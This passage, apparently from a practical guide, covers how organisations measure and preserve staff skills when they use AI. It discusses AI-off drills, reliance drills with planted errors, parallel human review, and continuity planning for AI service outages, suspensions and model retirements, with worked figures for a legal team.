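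The tests need to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound contracts, one person's squared d' has a standard error of about 0.8. That is precise enough to distinguish a lawyer who catches half the errors from one who catches 90 percent, but too rough to detect one month's loss of skill. If the lawyer who catches half the errors loses 15 percent of her capability each month, her squared d' falls by only 0.37 in the first month. Testing twenty such lawyers one month apart would still give an unclear result. If the same twenty went six months without practice, the expected loss would be about 1.5, roughly six times the standard error of their average change, provided they all lost skill at a similar rate.

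To find out how much practice prevents the decline, an employer would have to do more than measure it. It would have to assign lawyers at random to different amounts of practice, for instance none, one day a month and one day a week, and then test everyone unaided. Gan and Gan suggest introducing the AI tool to teams in random order and separately choosing at random who gets extra training. This would distinguish skill lost to the tool from changes that would have happened anyway. They add that equal hours of training do not guarantee equal learning, so the employer has to measure what people learned as well as how long they trained.

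The same experiment could test the assumption that matters most to Bauer's figures, which is how much people learn from checking correct output. Bauer calls this the single most valuable quantity to estimate. One group would practice by checking AI reviews, and another would spend the same amount of time reviewing contracts from scratch. If both did equally well on a later test without AI, ordinary checking would be enough practice, and the team could keep nearly all the time the tool saves. If the second group did much better, the lawyers would need regular unaided work.

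A team without such data could begin with short intervals, perhaps a day of unaided review each month, and retest its lawyers every few months. If their scores hold, it can lengthen the interval between practice days until the scores begin to drop.

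## Exercises without AI and human work done in parallel

A monthly day of unaided review gives lawyers practice, but their employer learns little from it unless somebody marks the work. Three exercises produce results an organisation can mark. In an AI-off drill, people do real or realistic work with AI switched off, as they would in an outage. In a reliance drill, the AI stays on but somebody has deliberately made its advice wrong, to imitate a silent failure. In parallel human work, people independently redo a sample of the cases the AI has handled, and somebody compares the two sets of answers.

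| Exercise | Question it answers | What else could explain a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-off drill | Can people do the work? | Harder cases than usual, or too short a deadline |
| Reliance drill | Do they notice wrong advice? | They could not have solved the case alone either |
| Parallel human work | Do people and the AI still agree, and who is right? | Either the people or the AI may have become worse |

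People can pass one of these and fail another, because doing the work and checking it take different skills.

### An AI-off drill, step by step

Suppose the five-lawyer team from the earlier examples sets aside a day for a drill. It first has to decide which task to test and which errors matter, because "contract review" is too broad to score. Gan and Gan advise naming the type of error, the point by which people must catch it and the information they would still have without the tool. The team might test for missing limits on liability, which could cost the company millions, and ignore clumsy wording.

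Some skills may not be worth drilling. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery could not open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. A hospital that had drilled every young surgeon in open abdominal surgery would have put much of that effort into a skill few of them needed.

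Next, the team needs cases with answers settled beforehand, such as closed files on which two senior lawyers independently reached the same view. Where real errors are too rare, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise sound cases, as software testers plant faults in programs. The drill also needs plenty of sound contracts so the team can count false alarms. If the AI is most likely to fail on a type of contract the company has only recently begun to sign, the drill should include that type.

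The cases must be new to the people taking the drill and equally hard each time. Trattner recommends rotating sets of cases matched for difficulty. If half the team gets set A in spring and set B in autumn, and the other half gets them in the opposite order, nobody will mistake a harder set for a decline in skill.

The organiser then has to block every route to AI, and the review tool is the easiest to block. AI also writes the summary above search results, suggests wording in email and word processors, and answers questions inside legal databases. Many people have a chatbot on their own phone. No Sloptober (2026), a personal challenge to go without language models for October, lists search summaries, chatbots, code review and coding agents among the things to give up.

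Participants can keep ordinary aids, but the organiser should record which ones, because a lawyer with a good checklist is taking a different test from a lawyer with only the contract. Trattner also recommends recording how the organisers checked for forbidden help and what those checks could have missed.

The organiser next sets the number of contracts and the deadline. The five lawyers can review about ten contracts a day by hand, compared with 40 using the AI. A drill with ten contracts tests only their reading, but one with fifteen, four of them urgent, also tests whether they leave the right ones until later.

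She scores the errors they missed, the sound contracts they wrongly flagged and the time they took. A lawyer who finds every error but needs nine hours for each contract is a poor backup. Unfinished contracts need their own column because running out of time is a different problem from misreading a clause.

A one-day drill produces too few cases to judge anyone, so the team has to pool results from several drills. Lost skill would show up as scores that fall from one drill to the next on equally hard cases. Doing worse without the AI than with it doesn't prove that someone has lost skill.

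In the debrief, the organiser gives the correct answer for each miss and asks how it happened. A lawyer who never read the clause, one who read it without seeing the problem and one who ran out of time need different remedies. The debrief also reveals gaps such as a list of standard terms that exists only inside the AI tool. The team should then retire those cases, since everybody knows the answers.

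### Recommendations from clinicians and flight-safety staff

In January 2026, Ong and colleagues, the eye doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff who compared medicine with aviation, made five recommendations for hospitals that use AI.

1. Hospitals should measure how well clinicians work without AI. They could set quotas of unaided cases, and use the results as a baseline for spotting a decline in the clinicians or in the AI. Britain's diabetic eye-screening programme already tests the people who grade its images regularly, but most doctors face no such test after their specialty exams.
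2. Medical schools and hospitals should teach basic skills before they introduce AI. They might withhold AI tools until trainees are competent, and then follow those trainees over time for signs of never-skilling.
3. The profession should define the minimum that clinicians must know about AI, including how it fails and where it is biased, and keep that knowledge up to date.
4. Teams should rehearse AI failures in simulations, to learn when to trust, question or override the tool. Where AI has become routine, hospitals could add unannounced "surprise breaks" from it, and clinicians should reflect on their decisions in a structured debrief.
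5. Clinicians should understand how a tool works in daily use well enough to know when to stop using it. Anaesthetists who use machines that adjust drug doses automatically already have to know when to take over.

Ong and colleagues argue for these proposals mostly by analogy with flying, and they do not say how large an unaided quota should be. A surprise break is a useful addition to a planned drill because staff cannot prepare for it by clearing their desks or refreshing their memory the night before. But it is harder to make safe on a ward full of patients.

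They also suggest that hospitals track how often clinicians agree with the AI, as a check on over-reliance. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a doctor who agrees with a good AI 98 percent of the time may be checking every answer carefully or checking none of them. Telling which requires seeing what she does when the AI is wrong.

### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose deliberately having the AI give bad advice. They compare these reliance drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff to see who clicks. Ong and colleagues cite the paper in support of surprise breaks, but those remove the AI altogether.

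Under one narrow definition, a person over-relies on AI when she tries to follow its advice on a problem she would have solved better alone. A drill based on this definition makes the AI perform worse than the person, either by editing its answer or by instructing it to make a mistake. In a demonstration of such a drill, researchers told GPT-4o mini to mislead the user convincingly. It then attributed a patient's heart sound to a narrowed valve, when the correct answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Without that instruction, it usually answered correctly.

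Their procedure has five steps. The organisation chooses a mistake that is significant but not obvious, assesses the risk, runs the drill, looks for harm afterwards and corrects over-reliance where it finds it. Correction starts with a warning and may progress to a training course. If many people fail, the organisation should consider changing the workflow or, in extreme cases, removing the AI.

Hunter and colleagues give the example of doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients' emails. The AI would insert a small but important medical error in about one reply in a thousand. The system would stop the doctor from sending that reply and would flag her if she tried. Most of these emails are not urgent, so a short delay should do little harm, and a doctor could suspend the drill for an urgent one.

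They raise four objections to their own proposal.

- **Real harm.** Somebody may act on the false advice. They reply that a manager can choose the timing, staff can have the right to suspend drills, and where the danger is always too high, as in nuclear command, the drill belongs in a separate training environment. They admit that people may behave differently there.
- **Anxiety.** Staff may resent knowing that their employer could trick them at any moment. The organisation should monitor morale and explain the purpose in a debrief.
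- **Too little trust.** People who have failed a drill may start to reject good advice. The debrief should make clear that AI can also find things they would overlook.
- **Evasion.** Some people may switch to an outside AI that nobody monitors. Here too the remedy is a debrief, which should explain why such tools may be unreliable or insecure.

The replies on harm are the most convincing because they change what can happen during the drill, while the other three depend largely on explanation. Excess distrust could lead to worse decisions where the AI is better than the staff, as the models were in the test on hidden contract clauses. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial to measure this. About 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills and feedback. If the third group did worse overall than the second, the drills would have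 made them too sceptical. The trial is only a design, so whether reliance drills reduce over-reliance is still unknown.

Under this definition, an organisation can call a doctor over-reliant only if she would have got the answer right alone, which a reliance drill can't show. If she couldn't have diagnosed the heart condition anyway, she needs teaching rather than a warning about vigilance. The organisation should therefore run an AI-off drill on similar cases before the reliance drill, to measure how well she does unaided.

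One missed error is also weak evidence against an individual. If one in a thousand AI-drafted emails contained a planted error, a doctor who sends 40 of these emails a day, 250 days a year, would see about ten such errors a year. Even with a 90 percent chance of catching each one, she would probably miss at least one. Results for a whole department would be more reliable and less likely to frighten people.

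Researchers already give participants wrong advice in experiments. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists studies in which people received false answers to law-school admission questions, or wrong predictions with persuasive explanations in a maze task. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers changed some of its ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating.

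The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of errors that were two points off, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. They also revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21 percent) as when it was right (17 percent). Many had therefore noticed something odd without acting on it. A drill that only asks people whether they trust an answer would miss this, so drills should record what people send, sign or approve.

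### Redoing a sample by hand

Parallel human work is the safest of the three exercises, because the AI's answer is still available and a client can receive whichever version is better. Suppose 20 people at a company handle 1,000 cases a month with AI and redo 50 of them by hand, at three hours each. If each person works 160 hours a month, the exercise takes 150 of the company's 3,200 staff hours, or about 4.7 percent. Each person spends 7.5 hours on it, roughly one working day a month.

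The people redoing the cases must not see the AI's answers first, or the comparison will measure how easily they are persuaded. A senior colleague who doesn't know which answers are the AI's should then decide each disagreement. Otherwise, the company would learn only that the answers differ. If people and the AI normally disagree on 5 of the 50 cases, a rise to 8 in one month could easily be chance, but a rise to 15 probably means something has changed. The supplier may have updated the model, the work may have shifted to a type of case it handles badly, or the staff may have lost skill.

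The senior colleague will not find mistakes that people and the AI share, because no disagreement draws attention to them. Ordinary cases also provide too few errors to measure anyone's skill. If 5 percent of cases contain a fault that a reviewer ought to find, a monthly sample of 50 will include two or three on average. Collecting 100 faulty cases, enough for a rough estimate of the team's detection rate, would take 40 months, and by then both the staff and the software would have changed since the early results. At 1 percent, it would take almost 17 years.

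The company therefore has to plant errors. It can replace some of the 50 live cases with test cases, run the AI on those too, and keep the workload the same.

| Planted cases in each month's 50 | Faulty cases per month | Months to collect 100 | Sound cases collected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 40 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 | about 320 |
| 25 | 26 | 4 | about 90 |

Planting 25 faulty cases a month is fastest, but staff who know that half their cases contain a fault will search harder than on an ordinary day, and only 25 live cases remain for comparing people with the AI. Ten a month looks like the better compromise. It also collects many more sound cases, which make the estimate more precise. Gan and Gan calculate that testing with 400 sound cases instead of 100 cuts the standard error of their d' score from 0.25 to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases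 when false alarms are rare.

These figures describe the team. Each person would redo only about 20 cases over eight months, five of them faulty, which is too few to judge her individually.

The same cases can show whether staff make good use of the AI when they have it. Gan and Gan suggest scoring the staff alone, the tool alone and the staff with the tool. Suppose the false alarm rate is 5 percent in all three conditions, and the staff alone catch half the errors while the tool alone catches 80 percent. By Gan and Gan's formula, staff who fully combined their own evidence with the tool's would catch 91 percent. If staff with the tool catch only 80 percent, they do no better than the tool alone and may just be approving what it produces.

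Such a shortfall can have other causes. People and the tool may tend to find the same errors, so using both catches few extra ones. Or the tool may give only a pass or a fail, which hides how uncertain the result is. A low score for the tool alone is easier to interpret. If that score falls on new cases drawn from current work, the tool has become less reliable on that work, and the company can find out before anybody notices a failure.

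### What organisations have tried

Most published examples of working without AI describe something done only occasionally, and few include a measured result. The largest collection is from the consultancy BCG, which surveyed 70 senior executives and interviewed a dozen company leaders. Half said they already saw staff losing skills, but only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or specific projects to address it.

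BCG describes a large Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, with case discussions, design exercises and industry briefings. A US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly contest in which teams have three days to build a working prototype without AI. Both give people practice in general problem-solving, but as BCG describes them, neither involves doing normal work at a normal pace. The bank's sessions, for example, would not show whether it could approve loans during an outage.

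In their daily work, Shell's junior staff must frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. This is close to parallel human work, because each junior has an independent answer to compare with the AI's. BCG says early results show better questions and faster progress towards independent work, but gives no figures. It also says some unnamed organisations run "AI failure drills", which put false or unexpected answers into training modules to see how employees react. These are reliance drills in the safe setting that Hunter and colleagues recommend for high-risk work.

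In software, working without AI has mostly been an individual choice. IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* reports that 59 percent of the 30,903 developers in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey said they intentionally avoid AI at work or school, and fear of losing job skills was a leading reason, at 17 percent. Avoiding AI for some tasks gives developers some practice, but nobody assesses it. The website No AI Fridays urges teams to turn off their coding assistants one day a week. It lists one participant, the web-programming project htmx, but does so jokingly, so it is hard to know how strictly anybody follows the rule.

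The American law firm Troutman Amin goes further than drills. Its *TCPAWORLD AFTERDARK* announces that the firm bans generative AI for all substantive legal work and writes the ban into its client agreements. The firm's lawyers presumably get plenty of practice working without AI. The announcement is also an advertisement, and it offers no evidence on the quality of their work.

Elsewhere in law, advice on working without AI is easier to find than examples of firms doing it. In September 2026 Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, considered a brief that contained suspect quotations and a suspect citation. According to Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), he imposed no sanctions but suggested that firms consider having lawyers write a first draft without AI, so that young lawyers get the training they need. In England, Legal Cheek's *AI is no substitute for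 junior lawyers, Law Society warns* (2026) reports that the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, says its members must remain able to carry out and scrutinise legal work without AI. Legal 500's *AI Is Changing How Lawyers Learn. That Can Be A Good Thing* (2026) proposes using AI to generate practice documents with planted problems, such as confidential legal advice that a junior lawyer must spot before the documents go to the other side.

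Large law firms do not yet claim to know how juniors will gain a deep understanding of law once AI does the repetitive work. Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* (2026) describes interviews with 16 senior leaders from some of the biggest commercial firms. The firms are placing more emphasis on critical thinking, but the researchers leave the question open.

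Hospitals are at a similar stage. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Eric Poon, who is responsible for health information at Duke Health, told a conference that when the AI is not there, "everybody is uncomfortable", and that part of his job is to ask which skills clinicians need to retain. The British eye-screening programme remains the clearest case of an organisation that regularly marks people's work against a standard, and it did so before the current AI tools arrived.

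### How the exercises fail

A drill without AI fails if people secretly use it, and those who depend on AI most have the strongest reason to do so. Many may not know they are breaking a rule. Fortune (2026), drawing on a report by the software company WalkMe, says 78 percent of executives want to discipline staff for using unapproved AI, but only 21 percent of workers recall any warning about AI policy, and 34 percent do not know which tools their employer has approved.

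Blocking AI websites on office computers doesn't stop people from using AI on their phones. For the few drills that matter most, the organiser can put people in one room with prepared machines. In other drills, she can look for contracts that one person finished in 40 minutes when the others needed three hours. She can also ask people to explain their answers. Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, told IT Brew that he recommends developers give an "oral defense" of the AI-written code they accept. The same kind of conversation would expose a reviewer who had copied her list of risks from an AI.

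People will hide less if a bad score doesn't count against them. Salesforce told BCG that introducing new performance reviews together with new technology made employees anxious and distorted their work. An organisation that wants honest drill results should keep them out of appraisals, at least until someone has failed repeatedly and had the chance to retrain.

Easy cases produce good scores and false confidence. The experts in *EduPanel* caught almost twice as many large errors as small ones, so an organiser could nearly double a team's score by planting large errors instead of small ones. Planted errors also test a team only on the kinds of mistake the organiser thought of. A clause that sets liability at zero pounds is easy to write, but it is much easier to spot than a plausible clause that is wrong for the deal. The best source of errors to plant is a log of mistakes the organisation's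 own AI has made, with the details changed.

Pressure for output will lead to more cancelled drills than any technical problem. Some employers now reward staff for using AI but not for working without it. Dagens PS's *Vd stängde hela företaget i fyra dagar*, a Swedish business article, reports that Meta has included "AI-driven impact" in staff evaluations since February 2026, with large bonuses for those who excel. It also reports that the payments company Block requires daily use. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that some workplaces require employees to use a set amount of AI-processed text or spend a set time on AI platforms. Sims, in *Forced to vibe code at work, programmers say their skills are deteriorating*, says similar rules have led Amazon employees to inflate their usage. Staff under such rules are worse off if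 they take part in an AI-off day, even when their employer has asked them to.

Clients can apply the same pressure, and Judge Subramanian cautioned them against demanding AI-assisted briefs just to save money. But employers can protect time when they want to. City AM's *Ropes & Gray offers junior lawyers 20 per cent billable credit* describes a law firm that lets its most junior lawyers count a fifth of their required hours for experimenting with AI. The parallel exercise in the example above would need less than a quarter of that allowance.

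The last danger is harm to real clients or patients. A planted error can end up in a signed contract or a medical record, so organisers should plant errors only in copies that cannot leave the test system. If a reliance drill has to use live work, the organiser should list every planted error, block sending until the drill ends and have a second person confirm that each error is gone.

A less obvious risk of AI-off drills on live work is that, where the AI is better than the staff, somebody receives a worse contract or diagnosis. The organisation can avoid most of this by letting people finish unaided, recording their answers, and then running the AI as a check before the work goes out. This takes little extra time and immediately shows people what they missed.

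## Planning for the loss of an AI service

Drills show how well people work without AI. A continuity plan sets out in advance when they should start working without it and which work they should leave undone. Both decisions depend mostly on how long the loss lasts, and in 2026 users lost AI services for anything from an hour or two to nearly three weeks.

### Outages of a few hours

Three of the most widely used AI services failed on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026.

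| Service | Errors began (US Eastern time) | Resolved | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9:26 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 9:30 a.m. | 1:07 p.m. | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 10:43 a.m. | 12:55 p.m. | A routing error |

*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the companies' incident records and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once for 93 minutes. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no Google announcement of an outage.

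Nobody has established a common cause for the outages. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic could be one of those partners, because it rents all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Anthropic has not said whether the Memphis fault affected Claude. Some users guessed that people locked out of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits that guess, but OpenAI's explanation does not mention it. Others blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no matching entry in Microsoft's incident history.

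Ookla, the company behind the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted six days of major disruption at the leading AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), a day counted if US users filed more than ten times a service's usual number of complaints. Claude had 39 of the 51 days, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two. A service that normally attracts few complaints passes that threshold more easily than one that attracts thousands, and complaints can also rise because a service has gained users. The count therefore shows that people noticed far more disruption, mostly at Claude, but not that AI services in general became eight times less reliable.

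The companies' own availability figures imply hours of disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) estimated roughly 20 hours of disruption to Claude's programming interface, through which other software uses the model, in the 90 days to late April 2026. Anthropic's early September figure implies about 11 hours. Notebookcheck calculated about 13 hours in 90 days for Claude's website and just under eight for ChatGPT.

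Outages continued in the autumn. On 11 November a fault in ChatGPT's logins and other features lasted about ten hours, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?*. Two weeks later ChatGPT had raised error rates for four hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). A plan for losing AI for one working day would have covered all of these cases.

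### Orders, contracts and retirements

Some losses last much longer. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. It did so because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days.

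The service came back slightly different. Anthropic had added a filter to block the hacking technique that prompted the order, and the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The suspension probably did limited damage, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order against a model that companies had built their work around for a year would have been far more disruptive. Such orders may not be a one-off, since Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

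Commercial disputes usually come with more warning. Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. After SpaceX bought it, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of owner, and that this was the longest notice it provided. Developers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor had no say in that contract and had probably never seen it.

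They kept their access in the end. OpenAI extended it on 12 November without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies signed a new agreement, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that it also covers OpenAI's newer models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. Moving developers to other models in October turned out to be unnecessary, but a team that ignored the notice kept its access only by luck. The sensible response was to choose a replacement and test it on real work, but to delay the full move until close to the deadline.

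Suppliers also retire old models routinely. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying customers within days after complaints. Companies that use a model through its programming interface generally get more notice, and Anthropic promises them at least 60 days. The replacement is usually better on average, but it may respond differently to the same instructions and make different mistakes, so staff who have learned where the old model goes wrong have to learn where the new one does.

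### Which tasks depend on AI, and how long they can wait

A plan starts with a list of the tasks that rely on AI, because a list of products can leave some of them out. The legal team from the earlier examples uses one contract-review tool, but a list of its tasks might show that it also relies on AI to search old contracts and translate foreign clauses.

The team then decides how long each task can wait, based on its deadline and how much postponed work would pile up. Suppose 32 contracts arrive each day. The five lawyers can review 40 a day with AI or ten by hand, so with AI they have room for eight more a day. The table assumes that they wait during a half-day outage and work by hand during longer ones.

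| Length of the loss | Contracts arriving | Reviewed by hand | Backlog at the end | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 16 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| One week | 160 | 50 | 110 | 14 |
| Three weeks | 480 | 150 | 330 | 41 |

After losing the service for three weeks, the team would need another two months to catch up. If it had cut staff until AI-assisted work filled every working hour, it would never catch up without overtime or outside help.

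The number of urgent contracts matters as much as the total. If ten or fewer a day are urgent, the lawyers can review them all by hand for as long as the outage lasts. If fifteen are urgent, the team falls five behind on the first day and needs a fallback beyond its own staff.

### Shared suppliers

Two AI tools may rely on the same supplier without their users realising, so one failure can stop both. The legal team's review tool may run on one company's model, in a second company's data centre, behind a third company's login service, and a failure at any of them can stop it. On 3 September Cursor blamed its problems on failures of Claude and Grok, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A developer who kept Cursor and Claude as backups for each other could have lost both.

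The providers' availability figures show how much protection a truly separate backup would give. Over 90 days, claude.ai was unavailable 0.6 percent of the time and ChatGPT 0.36 percent. If their failures were unrelated, both would be down together for about three minutes in that period:

0.006 × 0.0036 × 129,600 minutes ≈ 2.8 minutes

On the morning of 3 September the services were down together for 93 minutes, about as much as this calculation predicts for eight years. One joint outage does not prove a common cause, and services may fail more often in busy hours, which would make overlaps more likely. But a team that relied on the three-minute figure would be overconfident.

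The team can look for shared suppliers by asking each vendor which models its product uses, where they run, whether the product switches between them automatically, how much notice the vendor's own suppliers must give and what happens if one of the companies changes hands. Vendors may not answer fully, and Notebookcheck considers it close to impossible to tell from outside where two providers share a dependency. Anthropic, for example, uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to ITPro. The team should therefore keep at least one fallback that needs no outside computing.

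### The ladder of fallbacks

The team has five fallbacks, listed here roughly in order of how much normal work each preserves.

**A second AI provider** lets a team keep handling most of its volume, provided the team has arranged it beforehand. The team has to set up accounts, copy over the instructions and company terms, and get permission to send confidential contracts to another company. Signing up during an outage may be too late. On 3 September Google acknowledged a problem with newly created access keys for Gemini, one of the few services people could still turn to. Many users from other companies may also switch to the second provider at the same time, and its model will make mistakes the team isn't used to.

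**An older or locally run model** can serve as a backup, but an older model from the same supplier protects better against the withdrawal of a newer one than against an outage. Older Claude models kept working when the government order stopped Fable 5, but the September outage also took down Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. A model on the team's own computers can keep working through both a withdrawal and an outage. Notebookcheck points to Meta's Muse Glimmer, which needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, and notes that such models fall short of the large cloud models. A weaker model makes more errors for people to catch when they are already busier.

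**Conventional software** can search for a word, compare a contract with a template and mark every difference. This helps when a supplier has edited the company's own standard contract, because the lawyer only has to read the changes. It helps much less with a contract the supplier wrote. Conventional software also fails, sometimes at the same time as an AI service. NewsBricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026) describes a login fault that locked people out of Claude on 13 November, during a Microsoft 365 disruption that affected Outlook. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that Chase and Apple also had outages within that week or so, though Downdetector's research chief called the cluster partly a coincidence.

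**People working at reduced volume** can handle any contract, but only if the lawyers have kept in practice. After a Claude outage in February 2026, the founder Yuchen Jin wrote that he had not typed a line of code in two months, according to Hindustan Times' *Founder says productivity across Silicon Valley dropped 90% during brief outage*. The 90 percent in the title was Jin's quip, not a measurement. Another developer, who had built a product around Claude, compared his code editor to hieroglyphics.

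**Stopping the work** takes the least preparation. Somebody still needs the authority to order it, and the team has to tell suppliers and list what it has postponed. Stopping is a reasonable choice for routine contracts that the AI reviews better than the lawyers do. However, it creates a backlog, may cause missed deadlines and tempts staff to finish the job with an unapproved chatbot on their phones.

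Nobody has to try these in order. If the lawyers review contracts better than the local model does, they can use the model to sort them by type and value, then read the important ones themselves.

### Matching the fallback to the length of the loss

| Length of the loss | Example | Response for the legal team | What the team needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Outages of 3 September | Wait; use a second provider or people for anything due that day | Working accounts and a list of the day's deadlines |
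| Days | Login faults that keep returning | Review urgent contracts by hand and postpone the rest | An agreed order of priority and lawyers in practice |
| Weeks | Suspension of Fable 5 | Use another model for routine contracts and people for the rest; accept fewer contracts | Enough experienced lawyers to check a less familiar model; outside firms on call |
| Permanent | The cutoff Cursor's users expected | Move to a replacement and retrain | Written methods, and people who can teach them |

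A team can wait out an outage of a few hours because the backlog is small and the tool will probably be back soon. If the outage lasts several days, the team has to choose what to postpone, as a hospital does when its records system fails. If it lasts weeks, the team depends on people who already have the skill, because new reviewers would probably not be ready in time. If the loss is permanent, 60 or 76 days' notice may be enough to train somebody, provided the team starts immediately and still has someone who can teach.

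These durations suit contract review, but other work needs different ones. A customer in a support chat will leave within minutes, so waiting won't work there even in a one-hour outage. But the call-centre agents in Brynjolfsson's study still handled chats faster during outages than before they had AI, so working without it is a better fallback for them than for the lawyers. A research team writing a quarterly report could wait a week and lose little.

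### When to switch, and when to switch back

At the start of an outage, nobody knows which row of the table applies, but a team can work back from its deadlines instead of guessing. Suppose five lawyers have five contracts due at 5 p.m., and each contract takes three hours by hand. Each lawyer can take one and start as late as 2 p.m. If ten contracts are due, each lawyer has two and must start by 11 a.m. On 3 September, Claude was back at 12:16 p.m., so a team with five contracts due could have waited for it. A team with ten due would have had to start by hand at 11, but would have spent only a little over an hour working more slowly before Claude returned.

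ChatGPT ran normally for another 77 minutes before it failed too. If the lawyers had switched to it at once, each could have finished one contract, which takes 45 minutes.

The team also needs its own way of noticing a failure. Notebookcheck found that user complaints on 3 September spiked before the companies posted official entries. Duke IT's *AI* (2026), the university's incident log for that day, first mentioned Claude at 11:29 a.m., two hours after Claude's errors began. Partial failures are harder to spot. In mid-November a user reported that ChatGPT's mode for working with files could not create or read a simple file, although the chatbot still answered messages. An automatic check that only asked the chatbot a question would have missed this failure.

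A better test is to have the tool do a whole task. Each morning, somebody could run two or three contracts with known errors through it and compare the results with the previous day's. This would catch an outage, a broken feature and some changes in quality. The plan should name the person who decides when to switch, and a deputy, so that the lawyers don't each decide for themselves.

Switching back too early can lead to a second interruption. On 13 November Anthropic fixed the login fault, then reported more errors later the same day. On 25 November OpenAI was monitoring its recovery nearly three hours before IsAIDownNow judged ChatGPT normal again. The lawyers should finish by hand any contracts they started by hand, return routine work to the tool first, and keep urgent work off it until it has run properly for about an hour.

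### Rehearsing the switch

The simplest rehearsal is to remove the main model from a real workflow for a short time. Ticong recommends this and sets a useful standard for passing. Employees should be able to finish the same task through the fallback without asking for new access, rebuilding their instructions or waiting for an engineer. The legal team could do this for an hour every few months on routine contracts and record the time from losing the tool to finishing the first review.

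That test would not cover what happened on 3 September, when the usual alternatives failed together. Once a year, the organiser could also remove the second provider without warning partway through the exercise. The lawyers would then have to decide which contracts to review by hand and which to drop, using whatever list of priorities they can still open. If the list is stored in the AI tool, they will discover the problem without harming a client.

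### Duties on banks and other financial firms

European Union law requires financial firms to do much of this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and others. Its rules extend to ongoing digital services delivered through computer systems, which would include a rented AI model, though the act does not single out AI.

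Several of its duties match the steps above. A firm must document which processes depend on outside technology suppliers and keep a register of its contracts with them. Before it signs a contract for a critical or important function, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on closely connected ones. It must test its continuity plans, including switches to backup systems, at least once a year. For critical or important functions, it also needs an exit strategy that identifies alternatives, exit plans that are documented and tested, and a contract that keeps the service running during a transition period.

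These duties would help more with a case like Cursor's than with one like Fable 5's, because a contract cannot require a supplier to disobey a government order. They also depend on how a bank classifies its work. A bank might classify an AI tool that summarises loan files as a convenience, so that the stricter exit rules would not apply, even though its loan officers can no longer get through their cases without it.

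DORA also lets European authorities supervise suppliers on which many financial firms depend. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can therefore examine the data centres that run much of the AI banks use, but the list gave them no direct oversight of those two model makers.

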